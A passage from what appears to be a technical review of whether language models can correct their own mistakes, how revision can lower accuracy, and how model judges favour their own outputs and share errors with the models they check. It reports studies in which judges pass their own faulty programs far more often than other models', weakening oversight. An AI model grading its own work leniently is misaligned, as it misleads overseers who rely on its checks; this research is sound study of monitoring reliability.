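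A survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), found no earlier study in which a model corrected itself in general tasks using only feedback from prompted models. It found that self-correction works when the model has reliable external feedback, has had large-scale training in self-correction, or is given a task unusually well suited to it. Later evidence mostly fits these three exceptions.

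### Noticing, locating and repairing an error

To correct an answer, a model has to detect a mistake, locate it and repair it. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) tested finding and repairing mistakes separately. The models struggled to find logical mistakes, even clear ones. When they were given the location of the mistake and continued from there, their results improved on all five reasoning tasks.

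Models also have trouble locating mistakes in other people's work. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested models on students' incorrect solutions and found that the models had trouble even when they were given a correct solution for comparison.

A more recent experiment suggests that models can't always repair the errors they find. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave five models a mathematics question with an answer that could be wrong, and asked which of four explanations led to that answer. When the models reviewed their choices, they changed wrong ones 3 to 21 times as often as correct ones, so they did notice errors, but their accuracy hardly changed.

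The researchers then told the models whether each choice was right. Since three other options remained after a wrong choice, random guessing would fix 33% of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but GPT-4o fixed only 33%, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B about 17% each. The last two must often have repeated the rejected choice or switched to another plausible wrong one. Much of the benefit of this feedback came from the models keeping at least 97% of their correct choices.

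The two experiments are compatible, because Tyen and colleagues told the model where the mistake was, while Tao and colleagues told it only that there was one. A bare "fail" may therefore help a weak model much less than a message that identifies the faulty step.

### Comparison with people

Tao and colleagues also asked people to revise their answers under the same conditions. About 10 to 15 crowdworkers per set of questions did the explanation task and guessed the star rating, from 1 to 10, of a film review. The score for the rating guesses is mean squared error, the average squared difference from the true rating, so lower is better.

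| | Film ratings: error before and after | Explanations: accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% |

People improved on both tasks, while all five models got worse at rating films. However, people's first film ratings had a larger error than any model's, so they had more room to improve. Their revised ratings were still worse than the first ratings of four of the five models.

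The wording of the prompt also matters. The prompt presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the models to agree or disagree, which encourages changes. With a neutral prompt that asked for a revision only if they found a specific error, the models revised far less, and the loss on film ratings shrank but did not disappear.

Tao and colleagues also compared reflection with simply answering again. They write that no model gained significantly from seeing its first answer, but in their results Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on questions about the order of events, scoring 54.8% with reflection and 53.0% without (p = 0.002). They also argue that reflection without new information can't reduce a model's uncertainty about the answer. This is too strong as a general rule, because a model may not have used everything in the question the first time.

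### Tasks where a second look helps

Reflection works much better when an answer is easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues tested it on satisfiability (SAT) problems in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). A SAT problem has many short conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and solving it means finding values that meet all of them. Finding the values can take a long search, but checking them only requires going through the conditions one by one.

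All five models improved on SAT. Mistral Large went from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. No model turned a correct answer into a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

On the other tests, which included difficult reasoning and word games, the average effect was positive but smaller. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse with reflection in Codenames, a game where the model gives a one-word clue to several target words. It changed its clue in about 99% of turns, so it was replacing clues rather than checking them.

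Reflection can raise a model's accuracy even when the model corrects few of its mistakes. On expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, reflection raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 11% to 13.5%. But the model changed more than three quarters of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12% of its wrong answers. It had so few correct answers to lose that even something close to a fresh guess could raise its score.

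Stav and colleagues didn't compare reflection with asking the question again, so some of the gains may come from the extra attempt. The extra attempt seems unlikely to explain all of the gains on SAT, because a fresh attempt would have changed more correct answers to wrong ones.

This suggests that the telephone company should ask the model to check its reply against explicit conditions. Questions such as "Does the email contain an account number?" and "Does the notice period match the contract below?" resemble the conditions of a SAT problem. "Is this a good reply?" is more likely to make the model rewrite the reply than check it.

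### The break-even rule

A model that checks its own answers can lose accuracy even when it corrects a much larger share of its wrong answers than it makes wrong of its correct ones. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on reading comprehension, school mathematics and causal inference. In the reading test, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its correct ones wrong. But it started with 349 wrong answers and 2,921 correct ones, so it gained 122 correct answers and lost 159.

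Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, derives a rule for when revision pays. Suppose a check flags some answers as wrong and the model revises only those. Let p be the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, which is the check's precision. R is the rate at which revision repairs wrong answers, and D is the rate at which it damages correct ones. If the check flags N answers, then N × p of them are wrong and N × (1 − p) are correct, so the change in the number of correct answers is:

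change = N × p × R − N × (1 − p) × D

This is positive if p × R is greater than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

p > D / (R + D)

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are correct, and then revises them all. With R = 0.3 and D = 0.1, it repairs 6 of the 20 wrong answers and damages 8 of the 80 correct ones, leaving 78 correct. The total falls because only 20% of the revised answers were wrong, which is below the break-even share of 0.1 / 0.4, or 25%. If the model instead revised only 20 answers flagged by a check, and half of those were wrong, it would repair 3 and damage 1, leaving 82 correct.

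The rule also explains the result for Llama 3.1 70B. Its break-even share was about 13%, but only 11% of its answers were wrong. Better first answers make it harder for general revision to raise accuracy, unless the damage rate falls as well.

The calculation gives equal weight to losing a correct answer and repairing a wrong one. A company that considers the loss three times as important can multiply D by three. In the example, this raises the break-even share from 25% to 50%, so revising the 20 flagged answers would bring no net gain.

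In Zhang's results, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most on school mathematics, rising from 17% to 43% accuracy. This model normally solves most such problems when it reasons step by step, so the method used to get its first answers was probably poor.

The instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang tried five instructions on the reading test with 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral one lowered it least, and those that pressed the model to change its answer spoiled more correct answers than they fixed wrong ones.

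Zhang also trained classifiers to decide from the first answer whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5 7B on the reading test, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 81% to 72%, while revising selectively raised it to 86%. For Qwen3-Coder 30B on causal inference, revising every answer raised accuracy from 56% to 84%, but with the classifier, accuracy stayed at 56% because it blocked the useful revisions. These figures are exploratory, because Zhang couldn't confirm that every classifier was tested on questions that weren't used to tune it.

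### A wrong plan carried out correctly

The break-even rule makes precision important, but some errors are very hard to flag from the answer alone. Hegde gives an example from GSM8K. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each, so she earns $18. The model wrote:

```
16 × 3 = 48
48 − 3 = 45
45 − 4 = 41
2 × 41 = 82
```

Every equation in the answer is true, but the answer wrongly multiplies the number of eggs laid by the number eaten, and no later step contradicts this. Hegde's detector is a program that checks whether the equations are true and whether each number comes from the question or an earlier step, so it accepted the answer.

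About 67% of the model's wrong answers contained no false equation. The detector flagged only 12% of the answers in which the model had correctly carried out a wrong plan, compared with 18% of correct answers. A reply to a customer can fail in the same way if the generator takes the notice period from the wrong contract and then calculates the end date correctly.

The error doesn't show in the working, but it is obvious to a reader who goes back to the question. So the example shows only the limits of checking an answer for internal consistency. A model that rereads the question can find the mistake, unless it misreads the question the same way again.

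Hegde also tried a test in which a program turns the model's written equations into a formula, changes one number in the question and compares the formula's result with the model's answer to the new question. When the program changed the price of eggs to $5, the formula gave $205 but the model answered $450, which suggests that the model didn't reliably follow its written steps. Answers that passed this test were correct 61% of the time, compared with 32% of all the answers tested. But the test also rejected 46% of the correct answers, and it can't detect a wrong plan if the model uses the same plan for the new question.

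The detector flagged 540 of the 1,319 answers as wrong, and 87.6% of those were in fact wrong, just above the 85.9% needed for revision to repair as many answers as it damaged. Revision repaired 58 answers and damaged 50, a net gain of 8 that could easily be due to chance. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector with the same number of revisions would have gained only 66 answers, because revision repaired 12% of the wrong answers it received.

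The model was Llama 2 7B, which dates from 2023 and solved 28% of the problems at the first attempt. For such a weak model, revising an answer is close to starting again, which usually fails, and this is why it damaged 75% of the flagged correct answers. These rates are specific to this model, but the break-even rule applies to any model.

### Models trained to correct themselves

Training can change both rates. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which trains a model on its own attempts at correction. On competition mathematics, the repair rate rose from 9.5% for the original model to 14.5%, while the share of correct answers that the model spoiled fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. After training, a second attempt raised accuracy by 4.4 points. The training reduced spoiling more than it increased repair, and the two changes together lower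 the break-even share from above 60% to below 15%.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) extends the approach to mathematical proofs, where a correct final answer isn't enough. DeepSeek trained a language model to verify proofs and added a second check to catch problems that the verifier had invented. It then rewarded a proof generator for finding and fixing problems in its own proofs before submitting them. The resulting model did well on competition mathematics. However, the generator's skill at checking itself depends partly on the quality of the verifier, which is also a model.

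Training a model on errors it didn't make seems to work less well. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into correct solutions and trained three small models to recognize and correct them. On small Sudoku puzzles, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of the artificial errors but only 8% of errors that the same base model had made after ordinary training.

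Wu and colleagues checked how realistic the artificial errors were in multiplication and found that they covered more than 95% of the models' real mistakes. Even so, Qwen2.5 corrected 99% of the artificial multiplication errors but only 40% of the real ones. The researchers conclude that a model has to practice on mistakes that arise naturally in its own reasoning, as it does in reinforcement learning.

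Most current reasoning models have had such training and review their work before they answer, so a second prompt may help them less. In the explanation task of Tao and colleagues, GPT-5.2's score fell from 84.2% to 83.1% and GPT-5 mini's from 96.8% to 96.4%. In the study by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gained only 1.4 points on open-ended reasoning questions. All three models are weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may correct themselves better or have fewer errors to correct.

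Reviewing an answer within one chain of reasoning can also do harm. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *FoE*, examined five open reasoning models that often find one solution, then try others. Among cases where the first and later solutions were not both correct, the models went from a correct first solution to a wrong later one 13% to 21% of the time, and from a wrong one to a correct one only 1% to 7% of the time.

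Jiang and colleagues also inserted hints that an early step was wrong. While working on its first solution, Qwen3 8B corrected the error in 67% of cases. In later solutions, it mostly changed the wording and continued with the same faulty logic. A long passage of apparent self-checking is therefore not good evidence that a model has checked its answer.

### Repair with a proof checker

External feedback can remove the risk that a model spoils a correct answer by revising it. Lean, for example, is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. The model revises a proof only if Lean rejects it, so it can't spoil a correct one. Lean also reports where the proof failed and why, so the model doesn't have to notice or locate the error itself.

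In *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, Li and Li (2026) tested whether this information helps two models repair failed proofs. They varied the prompt's contents and gave each model four attempts per theorem. The table shows how many theorems each model proved.

| Contents of the prompt, besides the theorem | Qwen3.6 27B (of 167) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B (of 137) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to write a complete proof | 45 | 34 |
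| Instruction and notice of an earlier failure | 33 | 35 |
| The same, with the failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| The same, with the error message but no proof | 41 | 30 |
| The same, with the failed proof and error message | 40 | 12 |

When the prompt contained the failed proof, adding the error message raised the number of theorems Qwen proved from 18 to 40. An error message from a different theorem raised it only to 26 or 27. Most of the benefit of the correct message came from proofs written for an outdated version of Lean, where the message showed which names no longer exist. The error message did not help DeepSeek-Prover.

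But neither model did better with feedback than with a plain instruction to write a proof. Including the failed proof in the prompt led the models to copy it. DeepSeek-Prover reproduced its failed proof in 61% of attempts, but in fewer than 2% when the prompt contained a failed proof of another theorem instead.

The same problem appeared over 64 attempts on a smaller set of 11 theorems per model. DeepSeek-Prover succeeded in 25% of runs when it kept its failed proofs and error messages, and in 75% when it started afresh each time. For Qwen the figures were 45% and 63%, but with so few theorems that difference could be due to chance.

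A developer who has a reliable external check should therefore compare repairing a failed draft with generating a new one before building a repair loop. If the telephone company's pattern check finds an account number in a draft, telling the generator why the draft was blocked may help it remove the number. If the generator misunderstood the whole request, discarding the draft may work better than showing it to the generator again.

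### Reflection in a rigid format

Developers often want reflections in fixed fields so that a program can read them. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (Zhou, 2026) tested how this format affects the content of the reflections. Qwen3 8B answered 100 questions from HotpotQA, and after a failure it reflected either in free text or in a schema enforced by constrained decoding. The schema required one of five error types, such as "hallucination" or "formatting mismatch", and a rule for the next attempt.

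The model solved 50% of the questions when it answered in free text and 38% when it used the schema. In 96 of 100 first reflections, it gave the format of its answer as the reason for the failure. On 58 questions, it repeated the same formatting error until it ran out of attempts.

Sometimes the simple diagnosis was correct. A question asked how many centuries it took to build some dwellings, and the model answered "Three" when the answer key required "three centuries". When the model reflected in free text, it identified the problem but gave the same answer again. When it reflected using the schema, it wrote a rule to use the full phrase and answered correctly.

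It is uncertain how much the format hurts performance. The 12-point difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.059). Zhou also selected the questions by how the free-text version had done on them, including 55 that it had solved after an initial failure, which gives that version an advantage. Both versions relied on the known answers to detect failures, so neither shows how well the model would reflect without them. A larger model might handle the format better, but Zhou tested only this one.

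## Whether a judge favours its own writing

A language model that writes an email and then judges it may show self-preference, which means rating its own output higher than the quality warrants. It is not self-preference when a strong model rates its own answer above the others because that answer is better.

### Telling favoritism from good work

Suppose models A, B and C each answer the same question, and each then scores all three answers out of 10. These scores are invented:

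| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer by A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Answer by B | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Answer by C | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge places its own answer above another, is a simple measure of bias, but it can mislead. Judge A has a win rate of 100%, B of 50% and C of 0%, yet C is the biased judge. C gives its own answer two points more than the others do, but still ranks it last. A gives its own answer a 9, but so do B and C, so the high score is deserved.

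Comparing scores within a row keeps the answer fixed, so its quality can't affect the difference between judges, but a judge's general generosity still can. If C had scored every answer two points higher than the other judges did, the gap for its own answer would be the same without any favouritism. Researchers correct for this by subtracting each judge's usual generosity or by comparing ranks instead of scores.

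### The original evidence

The claim that models recognize and favor their own text comes mainly from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarize news articles, then choose between their own summary and one by another model or a person. They had no human ratings of these pairs, so their evidence of bias is indirect. When two models judged the same pairs, with one summary from each, their average preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, so at least one model favored its own too much.

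GPT-4 could also pick out its own summary from a pair 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When shown only one summary, it almost always answered that it hadn't written it, even when it had. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and the better a model became at this, the more it preferred them. They acknowledge that this correlation doesn't prove recognition causes the preference.

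### How much is just poor judging

A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a correct one may be biased, or it may be unable to tell which answer is right. If it couldn't solve the problem itself, it may not be able to judge other answers to the same problem.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separate the two explanations with a control. They take a question that the judge got wrong and measure the probability that it votes for its own answer over a better one. Then they replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measure again. They count only the difference as self-preference. On competition mathematics, for example, Qwen2.5 72B had a 54% probability of voting for its own wrong answers and a 34% probability of voting for other models' wrong answers, a difference of 20 points. Llama 3.1 8B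 was slightly less likely to vote for its own wrong answers (33%) than for other models' (38%).

The researchers repeated four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons. The control explained 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the individual results remained statistically significant. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, the effect reversed. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summaries than for other inferior ones, although in this case GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

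The 10.4% that remains is an average, and it seems to include negative results that offset some of the positive ones. More of the effect often remained in larger models. Llama 3.3 70B still favored its own wrong answers by 23 points on MMLU, the general knowledge test. The study shows that the usual measurements greatly exaggerate self-preference, but it doesn't show that every judge is nearly free of it. The models it tested are also old by late-2026 standards.

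### Eight judges and the same medical answers

A larger effect appears in a study of newer models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst, without knowing who had written them. Their main measure applies the row comparison to ranks:

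Answer Rank Bias = average rank from the other judges − rank from the author

A positive value means that a model ranks its own answer closer to first than the other judges do. All eight models favored their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The table shows five of them. The average places were calculated from the published win rates and biases.

| Model | Average place from other judges | Average place from itself | Answer Rank Bias | Win rate |
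|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | +2.94 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | +2.22 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +0.97 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | +0.73 | 30.2% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | +0.32 | 18.8% |

The two Qwen models resemble judge C in the invented example, because they rank their own answers low but still higher than the other judges do. Claude Opus 5 has by far the highest win rate, most of which reflects the quality of its answers. Its moderate bias of 0.97 is close to the maximum possible, because the other judges already placed its answers second on average and it could raise them by only about one place. Answer Rank Bias therefore understates favouritism in the best models and isn't a fair way to rank judges.

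The bias hardly changed with the instructions. It was 1.26 places when the researchers removed the five scoring criteria for 100 of the questions. In a test with 200 questions, it fell from 1.24 places to 1.15 when they labelled each answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The judges therefore favoured their own writing even when they weren't told which model wrote each answer.

A judge can favour its own writing in its ranks but not in its scores. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower (out of 5) than the other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. It probably scores all answers strictly, which is why Ansari and colleagues rely on ranks.

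The other judges' opinions are the only standard in this study, because the review by doctors is unfinished. If GPT-5.6 Sol is right about some of its answers and the other judges are wrong, the measure counts that as bias. It also counts taste as bias, since a judge that likes detailed answers may write them too, and rank them highly whoever the author is. The result of 1.22 places therefore doesn't contradict the finding of Roytburg and colleagues, who kept the judge fixed and changed the author.

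### Telling a judge that the work is its own

Labels can create a bias where a judge has none. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten models each select 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then scored their own and one another's selections from 1 to 7. Without labels, most models gave their own selections higher scores. This preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

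The researchers then labeled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points relative to the other label, regardless of the selection's true source. All ten judges shifted in this direction. Six raised their scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's, while GPT-5.5 did only the latter. In a second test, with research proposals scored from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

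These labels had a stronger effect than the names in the medical study, perhaps because a model doesn't always know its own product name, while "your own" is unambiguous. But Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that telling a model it had written a piece of code or taken an action made little difference to its rating. The model was more lenient when the work appeared in its own earlier turn of the conversation instead of in a message from the user.

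In one test, models wrote changes to software and rated whether the changes were correct. When a model gave its ratings in a fresh conversation, a working change had a 99% chance of getting a higher rating than a faulty one. This fell to 92% when the model rated the change later in the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the change in a single response. The effect was strongest for work that the model had written itself. A developer who tests a self-checking model on prepared examples may therefore overestimate its reliability in use.

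### Passing its own failures

In a live check, a judge's bias towards its own writing matters mainly if it passes its own bad outputs more often than other models' bad outputs. Giving one of its own good emails a 10 instead of the 9 it deserves does no harm if both scores pass.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured whether judges favour their own output, using criteria that a computer can verify. In one test, 12 models wrote programs and then judged whether each program would pass a series of unit tests. The researchers ran the tests to get the right answers. The table covers five of the judges. Its middle columns show the share of failed tests that each judge marked as passed, first for its own programs and then for those of unrelated models.

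| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Accuracy on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 | 97% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 | 79% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 65% |

A company that tested GPT-5 as a judge on other models' programs would expect it to miss about 19 of every 1,000 failures, but GPT-5 would miss about 380 of every 1,000 in programs it had written itself.

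Part of this gap arises because a strong model's mistakes are harder for any judge to detect. But even on tests that both GPT-5 and a comparison model had failed, GPT-5 passed its own failed answers about 5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's.

The ratio alone is a poor guide to choosing a judge. Llama 4 Maverick has a much lower ratio than GPT-5 but misses twice the share of its own failures. Qwen 3 235B shows no favoritism and misses few failures, but its accuracy is low, so it must reject many tests that the programs passed.

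The effect was much weaker in the other two tests. One used simple instructions such as "no commas". The ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but clearly above 1 for only two. The other used medical conversations, with reference verdicts from a panel of judges. Five of the 12 judges passed their own failures less often than those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was again the most lenient toward itself, passing 8.3% of its own failures and 5.4% of the others'.

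### Possible causes

If judges favor their own text because they recognize it, the preference should be strong where they identify the author correctly and weak where they don't. Pombal and colleagues found this pattern among nine of their judges on the programming test. The ratio was 1.88 for programs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it didn't. This isn't conclusive, because a model might decide whether a program is its own by how good it considers the program. Recognition also fits less easily with the medical study, where naming the authors slightly weakened the bias when it should have strengthened it.

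A judge may also favour its own writing because the phrasing is familiar. A language model assigns a high probability to the kind of text it would write, and it may treat that probability as a sign of quality. If so, it should favour any text that sounds like its own, whoever wrote it, and the preference for its own writing should vanish when all the texts are equally familiar. When Pombal and colleagues compared only the most familiar texts, the preference nearly vanished on medical conversations (a ratio of 1.03) but remained on programs (1.48). Chae and colleagues argue that familiarity can't be the cause, because a model didn't favour its own selections even though they should have been familiar to it. But those selections contained none of the model's own phrasing, so the result doesn't rule out this explanation.

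The judge may also make the same mistake as the generator. If a model wrongly treats every telephone contract as having a 30-day notice period, it will write this in the email and accept it when judging the email. It should then accept the same mistake from another model just as readily, whether or not the author's name is hidden. This could explain much of GPT-5's result on programs, since a model that misreads a problem when writing the code may misread it again when judging.

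Shared beliefs don't fully explain why judges favour their own writing, though. Roytburg and colleagues repeated their analysis using only other models' answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's. The results were less precise but otherwise similar, so some judges still preferred their own version of the same wrong answer. A mistaken belief also can't explain why the words "your own selection" raise a score. The preference probably has more than one cause, and the importance of each may vary with the task.

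### Remedies

Hiding the author's name is easy but achieves little if the judge wasn't relying on it. Removing phrases such as "your own answer" from the judge's prompt makes more sense, given the results of Chae and colleagues. The findings of Khullar and colleagues also suggest presenting each output to the judge in a new conversation, as a message from the user. The telephone company would therefore send the draft to the judge in a separate request, along with the contract and refund policy, instead of adding "Is this email acceptable?" to the conversation that produced it.

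Better criteria don't solve the problem, since GPT-5 passed its own failed outputs even when a program could check each criterion. Step-by-step reasoning isn't a dependable remedy either. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced self-preference in some models and increased it in others, especially in the Qwen family.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested a more structured prompt. They first measured the bias of 20 models on pairs of answers that two other judges had scored almost equally. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. For four models that favored their own answers, the researchers then replaced the usual scoring with five separate choices of which answer was more relevant, accurate, deep, logical and clear. The answer chosen most often won.

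This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average, but much of that reduction came from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 70%. The other three must have improved by less than 20% on average. The method also needs two answers to compare, so it can't be used directly to check a single email.

A judge from another model family can't favour its own writing, but it may still favour similar models unless the family is really different. On the programming test, GPT-5 passed about 22% of the failures of gpt-oss-120B, another OpenAI model, compared with 1.9% for unrelated models. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, found that 12 models that describe images all favoured their own captions, and that some also favoured captions by related models. They suspect that shared components and training data are the cause. *Who Judges Matters* cites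 earlier work in which judges favoured models that behave similarly, so a judge from a different company may still not be independent. Some tasks may not have this problem. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong tendency for judges to pass more outputs from their own family.

A panel of judges can reduce self-preference but needs several verdicts for each output. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five judges from different model families. On the programming test, GPT-5 judging alone passed its own failed outputs 20 times as often as those of unrelated models. The panel passed GPT-5's failed outputs about 4 times as often as those of unrelated models. On the simple instructions, the panel produced no reduction distinguishable from chance.

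GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so the panel could pass a failure only if at least two judges from other families accepted it. GPT-5's favoritism toward itself therefore can't explain most of the remaining gap on the programming test, and replacing the judge or adding more judges helps only with mistakes that the other models can detect.

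## The circularity argument: when checker and checked share errors

Using one language model to approve another's output can seem circular, because the second model may make the same mistakes as the first. The argument has five steps:

1. A check adds assurance only by catching errors that the generator makes.
2. A judge misses errors that come from false beliefs or blind spots it shares with the generator.
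3. Language models share many false beliefs and blind spots.
4. A judge's approval is therefore weaker evidence than its average accuracy suggests.
5. If a model produced the labels used to measure that accuracy, the same doubt applies to the measurement.

A judge that catches every insult adds nothing if the generator never writes insults, even though it would have high recall on a test set full of them. The telephone company needs a judge that catches the mistakes the company's generator makes, such as the 30-day notice period. If both models treat 30 days as standard and the judge doesn't have the contract, the judge will pass the email.

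*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a theoretical analysis of checks run one after another, also argues that developers have to test a verifier on errors made by the generator it checks. A verifier can be excellent at finding random errors and still miss many of these.

### Weak evidence is still evidence

An argument is circular in the strict sense if it assumes its own conclusion, as when someone trusts a judge because the judge describes itself as reliable. A judge's approval of an email isn't circular in this way, because the judge could have rejected the email. The value of the approval depends on how much more often the judge passes good outputs than bad ones:

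strength of approval = share of good outputs passed / share of bad outputs passed

Suppose 80 of every 100 drafts the company generates are good. In tests, the judge passed 95% of good drafts and 10% of bad ones. If those rates hold, it approves 76 good drafts and 2 bad ones, so about 97% of the approved drafts are good. But if the judge shares many of the generator's errors and passes 40% of its bad drafts, it approves 8 bad ones, and only about 90% of the approved drafts are good.

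Approval still raises the share of good drafts from 80% to 90%, but the share of approved drafts that are bad is nearly four times that expected from the tests. Approval would be worthless only if the judge passed good and bad drafts equally often. A gap between passing 10% and 40% of bad drafts is plausible, since GPT-5 passed 38% of the failures in its own programs and 1.9% of those in unrelated models' programs.

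Shared errors weaken a judge's approvals as evidence more than its rejections. When the judge rejects a draft, it disagrees with the model that wrote it, so at least one of them is wrong and a person has a reason to check the draft.

### How often two checks miss the same error

The same reasoning applies to two checks in a row. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim:

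joint misses = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁)) × √(p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of bad outputs that each check misses, and r is the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same outputs. If each check misses 10% of bad outputs, both square roots are 0.3, so the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09 × r.

| Correlation between misses | Bad outputs that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
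|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A developer who multiplied the two miss rates would expect 1% of bad outputs to get through both checks. With a correlation of 0.5 between the checks' misses, 5.5% get through. The second check catches 90% of all bad outputs but only 45% of those that the first check missed. It is still worth having because it nearly halves the number of misses.

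A less accurate check can be just as useful if its errors are independent. If the first check is paired with an independent one that misses 32.5% of bad outputs, both checks will also miss the same output 3.25% of the time. The pattern check in the experiment with 29 email drafts had a miss rate close to 32.5%, and the formatting and wording that got past it are unlikely to mislead a model judge.

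### Evidence that language models share errors

When two language models both answer a question wrongly, they often give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

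Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. Mistakes in the answer key could also add to the apparent number of shared errors. If the key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer appears to make the same error, and this affects accurate models most.

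Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Their measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, since two accurate models agree on most questions anyway. The difficulty of the questions seemed to explain little of the trend.

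The researchers also found that judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Nine judges marked the answers of 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5 72B, for example, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5 7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. Yet on a multiple-choice version of the questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 41%. After the researchers accounted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. These correlations don't establish that similarity causes the higher marks, but shared errors would produce this pattern.

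### Judges of a different design

Newer judges share errors too, even when they work in different ways. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev, a model that assigns a probability to each permitted verdict and writes no text, with three language models that reason before they answer: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All four graded the same essays, dialogues and other texts, which people had also graded.

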